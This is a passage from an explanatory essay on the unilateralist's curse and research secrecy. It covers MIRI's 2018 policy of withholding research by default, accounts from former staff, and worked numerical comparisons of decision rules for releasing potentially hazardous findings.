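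This supports caution, but it falls well short of justifying a policy of never publishing. Under the same assumptions, a group that never publishes gets an average value of zero per finding. If five people ignore the curse and each publishes whenever their own estimate is positive, the average is 0.21, and with twenty such people it is still 0.09. Perfect knowledge would give 0.40. With this mix of findings, the curse removes much of the value of publishing, but careless publication is still better than none.

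The mix of findings matters. If the average finding had a value of −1 instead of zero, five people who ignored the curse would lose 0.22 per finding. Publishing nothing would be better, and raising their bar for publication by a suitable amount would be better still, because in this model a sufficiently favourable estimate always justifies publication. The curse doesn't establish that most findings are harmful or that researchers cannot recognise the exceptions, and the case for publishing nothing depends on both.

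Bostrom and colleagues concede that people seldom measure the value of an action as a single number and that the calculation will often be impractical. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* examines a simpler case, in which each person has only a favourable or unfavourable impression of the finding. Suppose five scientists are each right 75 per cent of the time, and publication is initially as likely to be good as bad. One has a favourable impression, which makes the odds 3 to 1 that publication is good. If the other four have all stayed silent because their impressions were unfavourable, each of those impressions divides the odds by three. The odds are then 27 to 1 that publication is bad, so the first scientist should stay silent too.

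But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think. The others' silence then carries no information, and the optimist should go back to trusting her own impression. A universal rule of silence is therefore unstable among sensible people who share a goal. The post shows that one stable alternative is for each person with a favourable impression to publish with some fixed probability. If fifteen people could publish, and each is right 75 per cent of the time, that probability is about 15 per cent. A harmful paper then comes out about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everybody follows their own impression. A beneficial paper stays unpublished about 18 per cent of the time.

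The fifteen would do better to appoint one member to decide for everyone, who would be wrong 25 per cent of the time, or to take a majority vote, which would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. The people in the table do much better without any coordination because they know how strongly the evidence favours publication and can require strong evidence before publishing. A researcher who knows only that publication "seems good" has much more reason to consult somebody.

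Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved a result that makes such rules easier to keep. He considered identical people who share goals and cannot communicate. Once they have all adopted the best rule they can share, none of them can improve the outcome by departing from it alone. A researcher who understands the curse and cares about the common good therefore has no reason to want an exception for herself, unlike a fisherman who would gain by exceeding an agreed catch limit. Armstrong also noted that the group might do better if its members could take different roles, as the fifteen do when they appoint one member to decide.

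### Three ways to conform

Raising the threshold for acting is one way to follow the principle of conformity, the remedy Bostrom and colleagues proposed. They describe three general methods for following it and do not claim that any is always best.

The most obvious remedy is deliberation. People who share their evidence and reasoning may come to agree, in which case they decide using everything the group knows, which is the ideal result. However, deliberation takes time, is impossible if people do not know who the others are, and is risky when the evidence is itself the dangerous information. Well-informed people may also still disagree at the end.

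Another method is to adjust one's beliefs. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start with the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because real people start with different assumptions. The bar is a more useful version because a person can apply it without speaking to anyone.

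People can also keep their own opinion but defer to the group when they act. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". They illustrate it with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. The rule works surprisingly well in their model of five people, because the outcome depends on one person's error rather than the most optimistic of five errors. In reality nobody would accept it, and the tallest person may have poor judgement. Their more serious suggestions are to follow existing laws and customs where these would prevent the curse, to hold a majority vote, or to imagine how one would go. Imagining a vote helps even a researcher who guesses the result badly, provided she realises that she is more optimistic than most.

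This third method also preserves the independent opinions that make a group's judgement valuable. If each member adjusts her opinion towards the others' before expressing it, the group may end up unanimous but no better informed than one person. The commenter who described the guru recommended that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which lets them defer to the group while still forming their own opinions. A laboratory could apply this by asking reviewers to write down their estimates before they discuss a finding.

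None of the three methods requires a presumption against publication. Under the principle, a person who could single-handedly block a release should also be less ready to block it.

### What people do in experiments

A laboratory would not need a rule if people already raised their threshold for acting by instinct. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. (The lead author is Joshua Lewis, not the Gregory Lewis who wrote about biotechnology.) Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imaginary scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could force an outcome had the same goal but different information.

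In the experiments, people often forced an outcome when it looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from acting when action looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Their dislike of sole responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

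One of the games closely resembles the model. Baldava describes it in *Unilateralist* as part of a computer simulation built in 2025. A reward is in one of two boxes, and the group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member receives a private hint and learns how reliable it is. The simulation approximates the behaviour that Lewis, Allen and colleagues observed. In a group of three, the simulated players require a hint to be about 76 per cent reliable before they insist on box B, close to the ideal of about 75. In a group of forty, they require about 77 per cent, when the ideal is about 96. Increasing the reward from one cent to a dollar raises the reliability they require by about four percentage points.

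If researchers behave like these players, three co-authors who share a secret need little correction, while a laboratory of forty needs a lot. The comparison is imperfect because the players win or lose at most a dollar, opening box B doesn't advance their careers, and they know exactly how many other people are playing. A researcher usually doesn't know how many others are in her position, which probably makes it even harder for her to adjust.

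Evidence from related settings is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which companies corrected for the winner's curse very well. It also cites a jury experiment in which individuals responded to the unanimity rule roughly as theory predicts, although the theory predicted the verdicts less well. Companies that bid regularly can learn from overpaying, but a researcher may face a dangerous finding only once.

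### The objection from history

Many admired historical figures acted against the wishes of nearly everyone around them, which is awkward for the principle of conformity. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues observed that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. They called this embarrassing for their argument. The article published in 2016 drops Galileo and discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War.

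*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the objection further. Its examples include Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when his colleagues did not yet accept the need. The essay argues that people who want to act alone already face many obstacles, such as the instinct to conform, loyalty to friends, and punishments that range from lost funding to execution. It holds that another general reason to defer would slow progress in most fields, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should identify the specific harm.

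Galileo is a poor test of the model, as Bostrom and colleagues pointed out in a footnote. It is unclear whether many other people could have done what he did, and the Church was not simply making an independent estimate of the common good. The same reply works for most of the essay's heroes. Semmelweis's advice was easy to reverse, because his opponents could have tried hand-washing and given it up if it failed. Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, did not share the aims of the slaveholders who opposed her. This is the most convincing reply, but it also means that people who invoke the curse against a colleague have to show that the model fits their own case.

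Bostrom and colleagues also suggested that people remember unilateral action more readily when it succeeds, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme than the failures. This is plausible, but nobody has counted the failures. The reply weakens the historical evidence against the principle but provides no evidence for it.

The working paper's appeal to luck is less persuasive. The argument is that most of the mavericks may in effect have made the same bet, that science and innovation would turn out well. If so, their many successes count as one lucky result, and acting alone may have been unwise even though it succeeded. This is possible, but nobody can test it with only one history to examine, and a defender of almost any failed principle could say the same. The argument is still a useful warning that success with earlier technologies may be a poor guide to a new one whose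 effects nobody can reverse. Some commenters on the essay also made that point, while others replied that people in every age have thought their own technology uniquely dangerous.

The remaining reply is that people in the past were too deferential, so the curse helped by pushing them towards a better level of independence. This is sound reasoning but a serious concession, because removing the curse will make matters worse if people are still too deferential. The working paper compares this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a short blog post from 2017, raises a similar possibility, that people already conform by instinct about as much as the curse requires.

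Correcting for the curse could do harm if researchers are already too cautious. Suppose that, in the model, four researchers are so nervous about publishing that each undervalues it by 1. They already behave as if they had adopted the ideal bar for four people, and they release a beneficial finding with a value of +1 about 94 per cent of the time. If they then learn about the curse and add a bar of 1 as well, they will release it only half the time.

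Whether to apply the principle therefore depends on whether a particular group already leans towards or against independent action. Bostrom and colleagues thought modern science probably has little or no bias against it, since scientists win prizes for being original and for being first. They offered no measurements, but this seems true of a university department where careers depend on publications. It is less likely to be true of a laboratory whose staff worry constantly about speeding up dangerous technology, or whose rules already require a special reason to publish. Its researchers may already have corrected for the curse, and telling each of them to be more cautious would mostly suppress beneficial work.

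## Choosing the default: MIRI's decision to withhold its research

MIRI's researchers worried a good deal about speeding up dangerous technology, so in November 2018 the institute made it a rule to keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI expected that such decisions would usually be based on a specific safety benefit. Soares did not specify who would make them.

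MIRI adopted the policy for its research overall, according to its *2018 in review* (2019). The largest programme under the policy had begun in 2017. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. The resulting systems can be very capable, but it is hard to work out how they reach their answers. MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would let people understand a system and direct it to a chosen task. Its researchers tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject without constantly lapsing into nonsense.

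MIRI still published some theoretical work and exempted at least one researcher's whole agenda from the rule. One person familiar with the policy understood it to mean that a project's members could publish their work without any special procedure if they all thought it was obviously safe. The same person warned that people in machine learning, who are used to being rewarded for publishing, would too often judge their work obviously safe.

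### MIRI's reasons

Soares wrote that he was describing how he thought about the decision, not offering an argument that should persuade every rational person to do the same. His reasons differ a good deal from one another.

One reason MIRI withheld its research was that alignment theory might turn out to resemble probability theory rather than interval arithmetic, and so help capabilities research in unforeseen ways. MIRI thought it was very hard to predict which ideas an insight would lead to five or ten years later, so it treated many insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

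But the benefits of research are just as hard to foresee as its dangers. A mathematician working on probability in the eighteenth century could not have predicted modern drug trials or a program that recognises cats. A group that releases results only when it can name a specific benefit, but withholds them over dangers that nobody can specify, will tend to hold back general theory, which is what MIRI was trying to produce. Soares could reply that caution is right when publishing the wrong result would contribute to a catastrophe. But he also thought that a catastrophe was likely if nobody solved alignment in time, so failing to share a useful result could be just as harmful.

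Soares also reported that fear of helping capabilities research was making it harder for MIRI's researchers to think. They shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to check, and he suspected that these included many of the deepest ideas. The institute had tried closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious procedure and everyone's support. People said they thought more freely there and had wider-ranging discussions. Under the new policy, researchers could have an idea and tell their colleagues, and would need to consider its dangers only before telling outsiders.

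This is plausible. When Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim replied that people in biosecurity had a similar problem, and that having to separate what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost". But MIRI's evidence consists of reports from people who had chosen to work this way. Retreats may also be productive for other reasons. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) suggested that much, though probably not all, of the energy at small research retreats comes from their novelty and fixed length.

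Privacy can also help people concentrate. Soares observed that isolated people have often done early scientific work, perhaps because they can divide up a problem in their own way without constantly translating it into other people's terms. He did not consider this a major reason by itself. Ben Pace, another commenter on LessWrong, found it persuasive and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the confidence he gained from three years of working alone, but neither Pace nor Soares accounted for the isolated researchers who achieved nothing.

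Finally, Soares thought MIRI's unfinished ideas were of little use to anyone else. His example was Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of notes. James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in three lines of mathematics, and most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was likewise of no practical use to people building AI systems. Outsiders who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood what they were for.

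The example also supports the opposite conclusion. Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, as Soares himself mentions. If Faraday had shown his notes only to his own staff, Maxwell could have read them only by being on that staff.

The table shows how much of MIRI's case depends on danger. It includes one further reason, the freedom to decide later what to release.

| Reason | Would it apply to harmless research? | What it supports by itself |
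|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory may help capabilities research | No | A long delay, and permanent secrecy for some results |
| Researchers think more freely in private | Hardly, because the inhibition comes from fear of doing harm | Confidential discussions and drafts |
| Privacy helps concentration | Yes | Spending less time on outside audiences |
| Half-formed ideas help few people | Yes | Waiting until an idea is clear |
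| MIRI can decide later what to release, and to whom | Hardly, because there would be little to decide | A delay that ends in a decision |

Productivity was a large part of MIRI's case for withholding research by default. Soares expected the policy to speed up the institute's research significantly, so he was not asking it to sacrifice progress for safety. But the time saved by not writing papers could not justify forbidding a researcher to answer a question from a colleague at another institute. For that, MIRI needed the argument that sharing research could be dangerous.

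### How information hazards and the curse came into it

Soares mentions neither Bostrom's typology nor the unilateralist's curse in the passage that sets out MIRI's policy. Elsewhere in the announcement, he mentions Bostrom only for *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book about the risks of advanced AI, as an example of how ideas spread once somebody has made them clear.

In Bostrom's terms, MIRI was worried about a development hazard. Others linked such worries to information hazards more explicitly. Manheim said in the LessWrong discussion that biosecurity researchers avoid describing their defensive work publicly because "it could prompt bad actors to look into those things". This is an attention hazard, although he didn't use the term. Conjecture later used the word "infohazard" in the title of its own policy. By 2023 Thomas Kwa, a former member of a MIRI project, was using the same word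 for the ideas his team had kept private.

People such as Gregory Lewis brought the unilateralist's curse into the wider debate to argue for caution in discussing catastrophic risks generally. It has little to do with MIRI's stated reasons for withholding research. Soares worried that nobody could tell where an insight would lead, which would be a problem even if there were only one researcher. Showing that the curse is weak in a particular case therefore doesn't refute MIRI's argument, and anyone who cites the curse in MIRI's defence still has to explain why the remedy should be secrecy by default rather than a vote.

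### The costs MIRI expected

MIRI listed several ways in which the policy would make its work harder:

- It would be harder to attract new researchers and to find out who worked well with whom.
- MIRI would do less to speed up useful research elsewhere.
- Visitors and outside scholars would give less scientific feedback.
- Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

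Soares expected these drawbacks to be substantial. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he thought MIRI would probably suffer the others in full. The drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less scarce, and MIRI had come to believe that other people were better placed to do outreach.

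Commenters on LessWrong saw further drawbacks for people outside the institute. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout, who planned a dissertation on limiting the impact of AI systems, expected to be frustrated if the work duplicated insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson worried about future recruits, because someone who might join MIRI in five years would probably prepare by reading its work, and even rough notes would help a dedicated reader. Pace, who found the policy sensible for research, still called it "a very bad strategy from the perspective of outreach".

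At first the policy's drawbacks for MIRI itself looked manageable. The institute had gained three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and in 2019 it thought it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of the year. In 2020 it received about $6.4 million from donors, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and did not hold its usual winter fundraiser.

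These figures show that a group can keep its donors while withholding most of its research, but MIRI had already been publishing for years. People who followed MIRI's funding recall that Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of its earlier work but gave it a substantial grant after the paper on logical induction impressed them. A new group with no published work would find it harder to earn the same trust.

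Donors may find it hard to tell whether a group that publishes nothing has important secrets, has produced nothing worth publishing, or has members who enjoy believing that their secrets are important. One of MIRI's defenders replied that outsiders had hardly checked its research when it was public, since most academics had no interest in it and the few people who engaged with it mostly said that they did not see why it would work. That fairly describes what MIRI lost in the short run, but such objections are useful feedback, and a published paper can also find a competent critic years later.

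MIRI's annual reports became more important as a result. In 2019 MIRI reported slower progress than it had hoped for, which at least suggests that it was not simply promoting itself, but donors were still relying on its own assessment of its work.

### Delay as an option

The best general argument for delay is that a group can publish a finding later but cannot take it back once it is published. Soares wanted MIRI to be able to decide later which ideas to develop, and whether to share them with the public or only with groups that had good security and were committed to the common good.

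An example with made-up numbers shows what this option can be worth. Suppose a finding has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Publishing it today is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Suppose the group instead waits a year, learns whether the finding is beneficial, and publishes only if it is. Even if the delay loses a fifth of the benefit, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. That is better than publishing immediately, even though publishing immediately already looked worthwhile.

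This works only if somebody looks at the finding again. Otherwise it stays secret and is worth nothing. In the example, waiting is better than publishing at once only if the chance of a later review is above about 42 per cent. Researchers who have moved to another project have little reason to reopen an old one, and a review gets harder when the people who understood the work leave. Soares set no date for reviewing withheld results, so a delay meant to be temporary can easily become permanent.

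Waiting also helps only if the group learns something in the meantime. Soares thought it could take a long time to discover where an insight leads. The usual way to find out is to let many people work on it, which secrecy prevents. After a year of private study, a handful of colleagues will have lost a fifth of the benefit and may be almost as uncertain as they were at the start.

### When other groups have the same finding

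Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to publish a result, the less time others would have to build on it and the more likely someone else was to discover it independently. Independent discovery can remove most of the value of waiting.

Suppose ten groups have the same harmful finding, and the harm is about as large as a typical error in judging it. In the model of the curse, a group that relies on its own judgement publishes such a finding 16 per cent of the time. If one group resolves never to publish, the chance that the other nine all stay quiet is

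0.84⁹ ≈ 21%

If the tenth group had relied on its own judgement like the others, the chance of the finding staying secret would have been 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. Its commitment to withhold the finding therefore raises that chance by only three or four percentage points. The same commitment would raise it from 59 to 71 per cent if there were only two other groups, and from 84 to 100 per cent if nobody else had the finding.

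These figures are for groups that make independent errors. If half the variance of each group's error is shared, all nine groups still keep quiet only about 48 per cent of the time.

The earlier example now looks different. If nine other groups have the finding and it is harmful, there is a 79 per cent chance that one of them publishes it while the first group waits. Waiting is then worth only

0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 10 × 0.79 ≈ 1.6

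This is less than the 2 units from publishing at once. On these figures, waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance that somebody else releases a harmful finding exceeds 70 per cent. The calculation treats a harmful release as equally bad whenever it happens. If people could use the extra time to prepare, a group might be right to wait even above that threshold.

MIRI had some reason to think that few others would find what it found, because it was deliberately avoiding the methods that most AI researchers use. But secrecy makes such a belief hard to check. Kwa's team kept its ideas private for most of a year before talking to a researcher outside the project. According to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), the team learned from this conversation that its ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to promise many easy discoveries.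 A group that never shows its ideas to outsiders may keep protecting ideas that outsiders already know.

AI systems that do research should shorten the time to rediscovery, at least for some findings. The rival developer described earlier had a list of forty changes that might cut its training bill, but didn't test them because testing them all would have cost $2 million for an expected gain of $1 million. If AI agents reduced the cost of each test from $50,000 to $20,000, the whole list would cost $800,000, and the rival would test it without any hint. Keeping the trick secret would then gain a laboratory much less time.

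The effect grows over several years. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that somebody else finds and publishes a result. The chance that it is still secret after five years is about 33 per cent. If AI doubles the speed of research, so that five years produce as many attempts as ten did before, that chance falls to about 11 per cent.

Both examples are hypothetical, and they apply better to training tricks than to MIRI's theoretical research. An AI agent can test a training trick by running it and measuring the result. Soares admitted that progress in deconfusion mostly had to be judged by abstract argument, so an automated search would have less to guide it.

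Faster research also makes publication riskier, because developers can exploit a new idea sooner. But it may help a group withholding a finding to work out where that finding leads. As research speeds up, groups should probably review their withheld findings more often. A five-year delay may have been reasonable when rivals needed ten years to catch up, but it achieves little if they need only two.

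### What became of the withheld research

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress on the programme but disappointing concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue it, and others began looking for new approaches.

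In MIRI's update, Soares gave three possible explanations. MIRI might have done the work badly, the subject might be too difficult, or the underlying theory might be flawed. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. He did not list secrecy as a cause, although it could have contributed to the first problem.

The failure is weak evidence against the policy. MIRI was attempting something very difficult, and nobody knows how an open version of the project would have done. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment research that other people were doing in public. Still, Soares had predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research significantly, and two years later he was abandoning the main project partly because it was too slow. It might have been even slower without the policy, but there is little sign of the speedup he predicted.

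The outcome gives even less information about the danger. MIRI may have kept ideas out of circulation that would have helped somebody build more powerful AI, or the ideas may have been useless for that purpose too. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the ideas, and people at MIRI who have seen them can't easily explain their judgment without revealing them. A group that withholds research by default will seldom learn from experience whether it is too cautious, because it never sees what would have happened if it had published.

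Failure is still a good occasion to reconsider secrecy. An approach its inventors have abandoned is probably less dangerous than they feared, and describing what went wrong could save others from repeating it. MIRI's update described the failed approach only in general terms, as an attempt to find practical foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. A student such as TurnTrout could learn from this that one attempt had failed, but not which ideas to avoid.

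### Working under secrecy

Two accounts by former staff describe what the secrecy was like. They concern different periods, and neither covers the main years of the 2017 programme.

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before it announced the policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), whose title also refers to the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected training organisation, she recalled that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. The question might have forced someone with a secret project to reveal that it existed. Instead, researchers were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people working on similar things. She also said that somebody discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when people would develop advanced AI, because discussing the question openly might make advanced AI arrive sooner.

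Soares instead remembered that various researchers had wanted to do closed work and then spent a lot of time arguing about how much should be private, including who was on each project. He told them to come to him if they were having trouble, so that they could get back to their research. Taylor insisted that she had heard the rule from above at a meeting, but said that not everyone remembered it and that MIRI might have changed it after she complained. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, strongly disputed other parts of her account, which dealt with mental health in the community around MIRI.

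People who had worked on government secrets pointed out that such rules are normal in that work. If each employee knows only what she needs to know, a single leak does less damage. That is a good reason to keep technical details within a project, but not to forbid colleagues from asking what somebody is working on. A researcher could answer that the project was secret, which would reveal very little about how to build AI. MIRI was also small enough to need all the internal criticism it could get.

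Kwa's account is more useful for judging secrecy as a research method. In September 2022, he joined a small team that Soares advised for about one week in six. The team gradually came to aim at understanding how an idealised mind pursues its goals, largely by learning to think about the question as Soares did. According to Bird Concept and colleagues, members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group but could share their own as they saw fit.

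This distinction was very hard to apply because the members were trying to absorb Soares's way of thinking and could seldom tell which of their ideas were entirely their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights it drew on and where those had come from. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing at all. MIRI had hoped that privacy would free researchers from constantly assessing the dangers of their ideas, but members of this team still had to assess them whenever they wanted to talk to an outsider. The process was tedious enough that they mostly avoided those conversations.

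Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from the project's own team because they were close to capabilities insights. He reasoned that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too small to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thought full access would probably have made the project more successful, but wasn't sure.

The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities research. One member later estimated, very roughly, a 15 per cent chance that the way of thinking was useful for capabilities at all. If it was, the chance that it would spread was perhaps 15 per cent even if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if the team talked to many people. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2 to 8 per cent. The member had earlier thought it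 three times as likely that the way of thinking was useful, which would make the risk about 7 to 23 per cent.

Talking to many people instead of being careful therefore added about 5 percentage points of risk by the later estimate and about 16 by the earlier one. If the team had very little chance of success, even the smaller figure might outweigh the benefit of outside advice. But a team that is making no progress has less reason to believe its ideas are powerful. Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious, and suggested that such projects could stay public until they began to produce impressive results and then become private. They would then get criticism when they most need it, although some early ideas might turn out to be dangerous.

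Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard the outsider's criticisms earlier. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, thought the security rules were basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. He agreed that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Peter Barnett's view of the project was somewhere between Kwa's and Gillen's.

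Secrecy was only one of the team's problems. Its members had little research experience, struggled to find concrete problems, and often had trouble communicating with Soares. Gillen thought the communication problems had roughly halved their speed. Soares replied that he had agreed to mentor the team only reluctantly and had offered limited attention from the start. He also said that, under the agreement he had made, the other members owed their confidentiality to their colleague Vivek Hebbar and to his judgement. He added that perhaps nobody had successfully explained this to them. If so, they may have kept more secrets than anyone had asked them to.

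### From private research to public persuasion

MIRI changed direction again in 2023 and explained why in its 2024 strategy update. Its main aim was now to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Policy and communications would probably take priority over research, which MIRI no longer expected to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. One member of the institute dissented, arguing that MIRI could contribute more in the medium to long term through technical research, particularly research that would help regulators.

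The update attributes the change to MIRI's growing pessimism about technical solutions and growing hope about public opinion, not to a verdict on secrecy. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction than they expected. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, opened a meeting there by asking the participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

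However, the change undermines part of the original case for withholding research. Soares had accepted in 2018 that the danger of helping capabilities research would matter less if AGI was close. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Some also thought that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build it. If they were right, keeping a new theory secret would delay AGI very little.

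The judgement that MIRI should leave outreach to others had also made secrecy easier to accept. Once persuading the public became its main task, the institute had more to lose by being unable to show its work. It could still explain why it thought AI was dangerous without releasing technical ideas, and it did so in much of its public argument. By late 2024, according to a member of its communications team, MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before, so it also had fewer new results to withhold.

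## Choosing the decision rule: one person, a majority, unanimity or silence

A default covers findings that nobody examines, but a laboratory also needs a rule for combining several people's opinions into one decision about the findings they do examine. Depending on the rule, the same five people with the same opinions can release more than half of the harmful findings they see, or almost none.

### Five reviewers and seven rules

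Suppose five reviewers examine every finding, and each has an 84.13 per cent chance of correctly judging whether publication would do more good than harm. A person acting alone in the main example of the curse has the same chance of being right. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that they vote as they think. The figures in the table are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in a real laboratory.

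| Rule | Harmful findings released | Good findings withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Any two may release | 18.1% | 0.3% |
| One appointed reviewer decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Three of five must approve | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four of five must approve | 0.3% | 18.1% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 57.8% |
| Silence, whatever the reviewers think | 0% | 100% |

Letting one appointed reviewer decide is clearly worse than a majority vote, which releases harmful findings and withholds good ones only a fifth as often. The other rules reduce one of these mistakes but increase the other, and each added approval withholds more good findings for every harmful one it stops. Requiring four approvals instead of three stops about 28 more harmful findings per thousand and withholds 150 more good ones per thousand. Requiring a fifth stops fewer than three more harmful findings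 per thousand and withholds almost 400 more good ones.

### How well a majority does in the original paper

Bostrom and colleagues compared majority voting with other strategies for a group of five and found that it came close to what perfect knowledge would achieve. Their graph shows the result separately for each possible value of a finding. Averaging over the mix of findings they assumed, in which half are harmful, gives these values per finding:

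| Strategy | Average value |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.40 |
| Pooling all the evidence | 0.36 |
| Majority vote | 0.35 |
| Each person applies the ideal bar alone | 0.33 |
| The tallest person decides | 0.28 |
| Each person publishes on her own judgement | 0.21 |
| Silence | 0 |

A majority vote works well because its result depends on the middle opinion of the five reviewers, so one very optimistic reviewer has little effect. It does slightly worse than pooling the evidence because it ignores how strongly each reviewer holds their view. That slightly worse result may be acceptable when the evidence is dangerous, since the reviewers can vote without sharing everything they know.

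Bostrom and colleagues noted that majority voting has well-known problems and thought the best norm would probably combine several norms, chosen according to existing laws and how easily people can communicate. They also left open who should vote. Their basic proposal gives a vote to everyone who could carry out the act, mainly because such people are often easy to identify. But some people lack the means only because they decided long ago that the act was a bad idea. For example, researchers who thought a project too dangerous to join will not be on its team, so a vote among team members will lean towards publishing.

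The vote could instead include everyone competent to judge, or everyone the act would affect. Bostrom and colleagues also considered excluding a party from the vote. If one of five countries intends to go ahead with a project whatever the result, the other four may reasonably refuse to count its vote, because it is giving up nothing in return.

The comparison is limited to a mix of findings in which harm is as common as benefit and, on average, as large. A laboratory worried about catastrophe is concerned with a different mix and may be tempted to give every reviewer a veto.

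### A veto is the curse in reverse

When all five reviewers must approve, the most pessimistic one decides, which makes this a spoiler case. The figures for unanimity in the first table are the same as those for "anyone may release", with the columns swapped. A group that switches from "anyone may release" to unanimity is therefore still subject to the curse, but the bias is now towards withholding instead of release.

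Bostrom and colleagues treat one person's power to block an action as the same problem as one person's power to take it. They illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. A treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it can fail in the same way. A reviewer with a veto should therefore also correct for the curse, by asking how valuable the finding is likely to be if she is the only one who objects to it. The same applies to project members at Conjecture, where the approval rule lets each of them block a release.

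A veto can still be useful when the group does not serve the common good. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of mafia bosses who form a cartel that any one of them can wreck by leaving. Everybody else may be better off if the bosses find it hard to cooperate. A milder case is a company whose reviewers would all profit from an impressive announcement, where one reluctant reviewer with a veto might protect the public. But the argument for that veto depends on the reviewers' motives, and bringing in an outside reviewer might address that problem more directly.

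Economists studied these structures long before anyone named the curse. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two kinds of organisation whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead as soon as any one member approves it, while in a "hierarchy" it must win approval at every level. A unilateralist situation is a polyarchy, and a laboratory where each manager must sign off a paper is a hierarchy.

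With two reviewers like the ones above, a polyarchy releases 29 per cent of harmful findings and withholds 2.5 per cent of good ones. A hierarchy reverses these rates. The hierarchy is better if the expected harm from the bad findings exceeds the expected benefit from the good ones, and otherwise the polyarchy is better.

A hierarchy and a committee with a unanimity rule both need everyone's approval, but in a committee everybody evaluates the project, while in a hierarchy the second person looks at it only if the first has approved. Sah and Stiglitz were interested in the savings on evaluation, but a hierarchy also reduces the number of people who see a dangerous finding and could release it. If five reviewers look in turn and stop at the first objection, an average of only 1.2 of them see a harmful finding.

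### How the stakes determine the rule

The right balance between the two mistakes depends on the stakes ratio, which is the chance that a finding is harmful times the size of the harm, divided by the chance that it is beneficial times the size of the benefit. Suppose a quarter of the findings that reach the reviewers are harmful, and a harmful one does 60 times as much damage as a good one does good. The ratio is then

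(0.25 × 60) / (0.75 × 1) = 20

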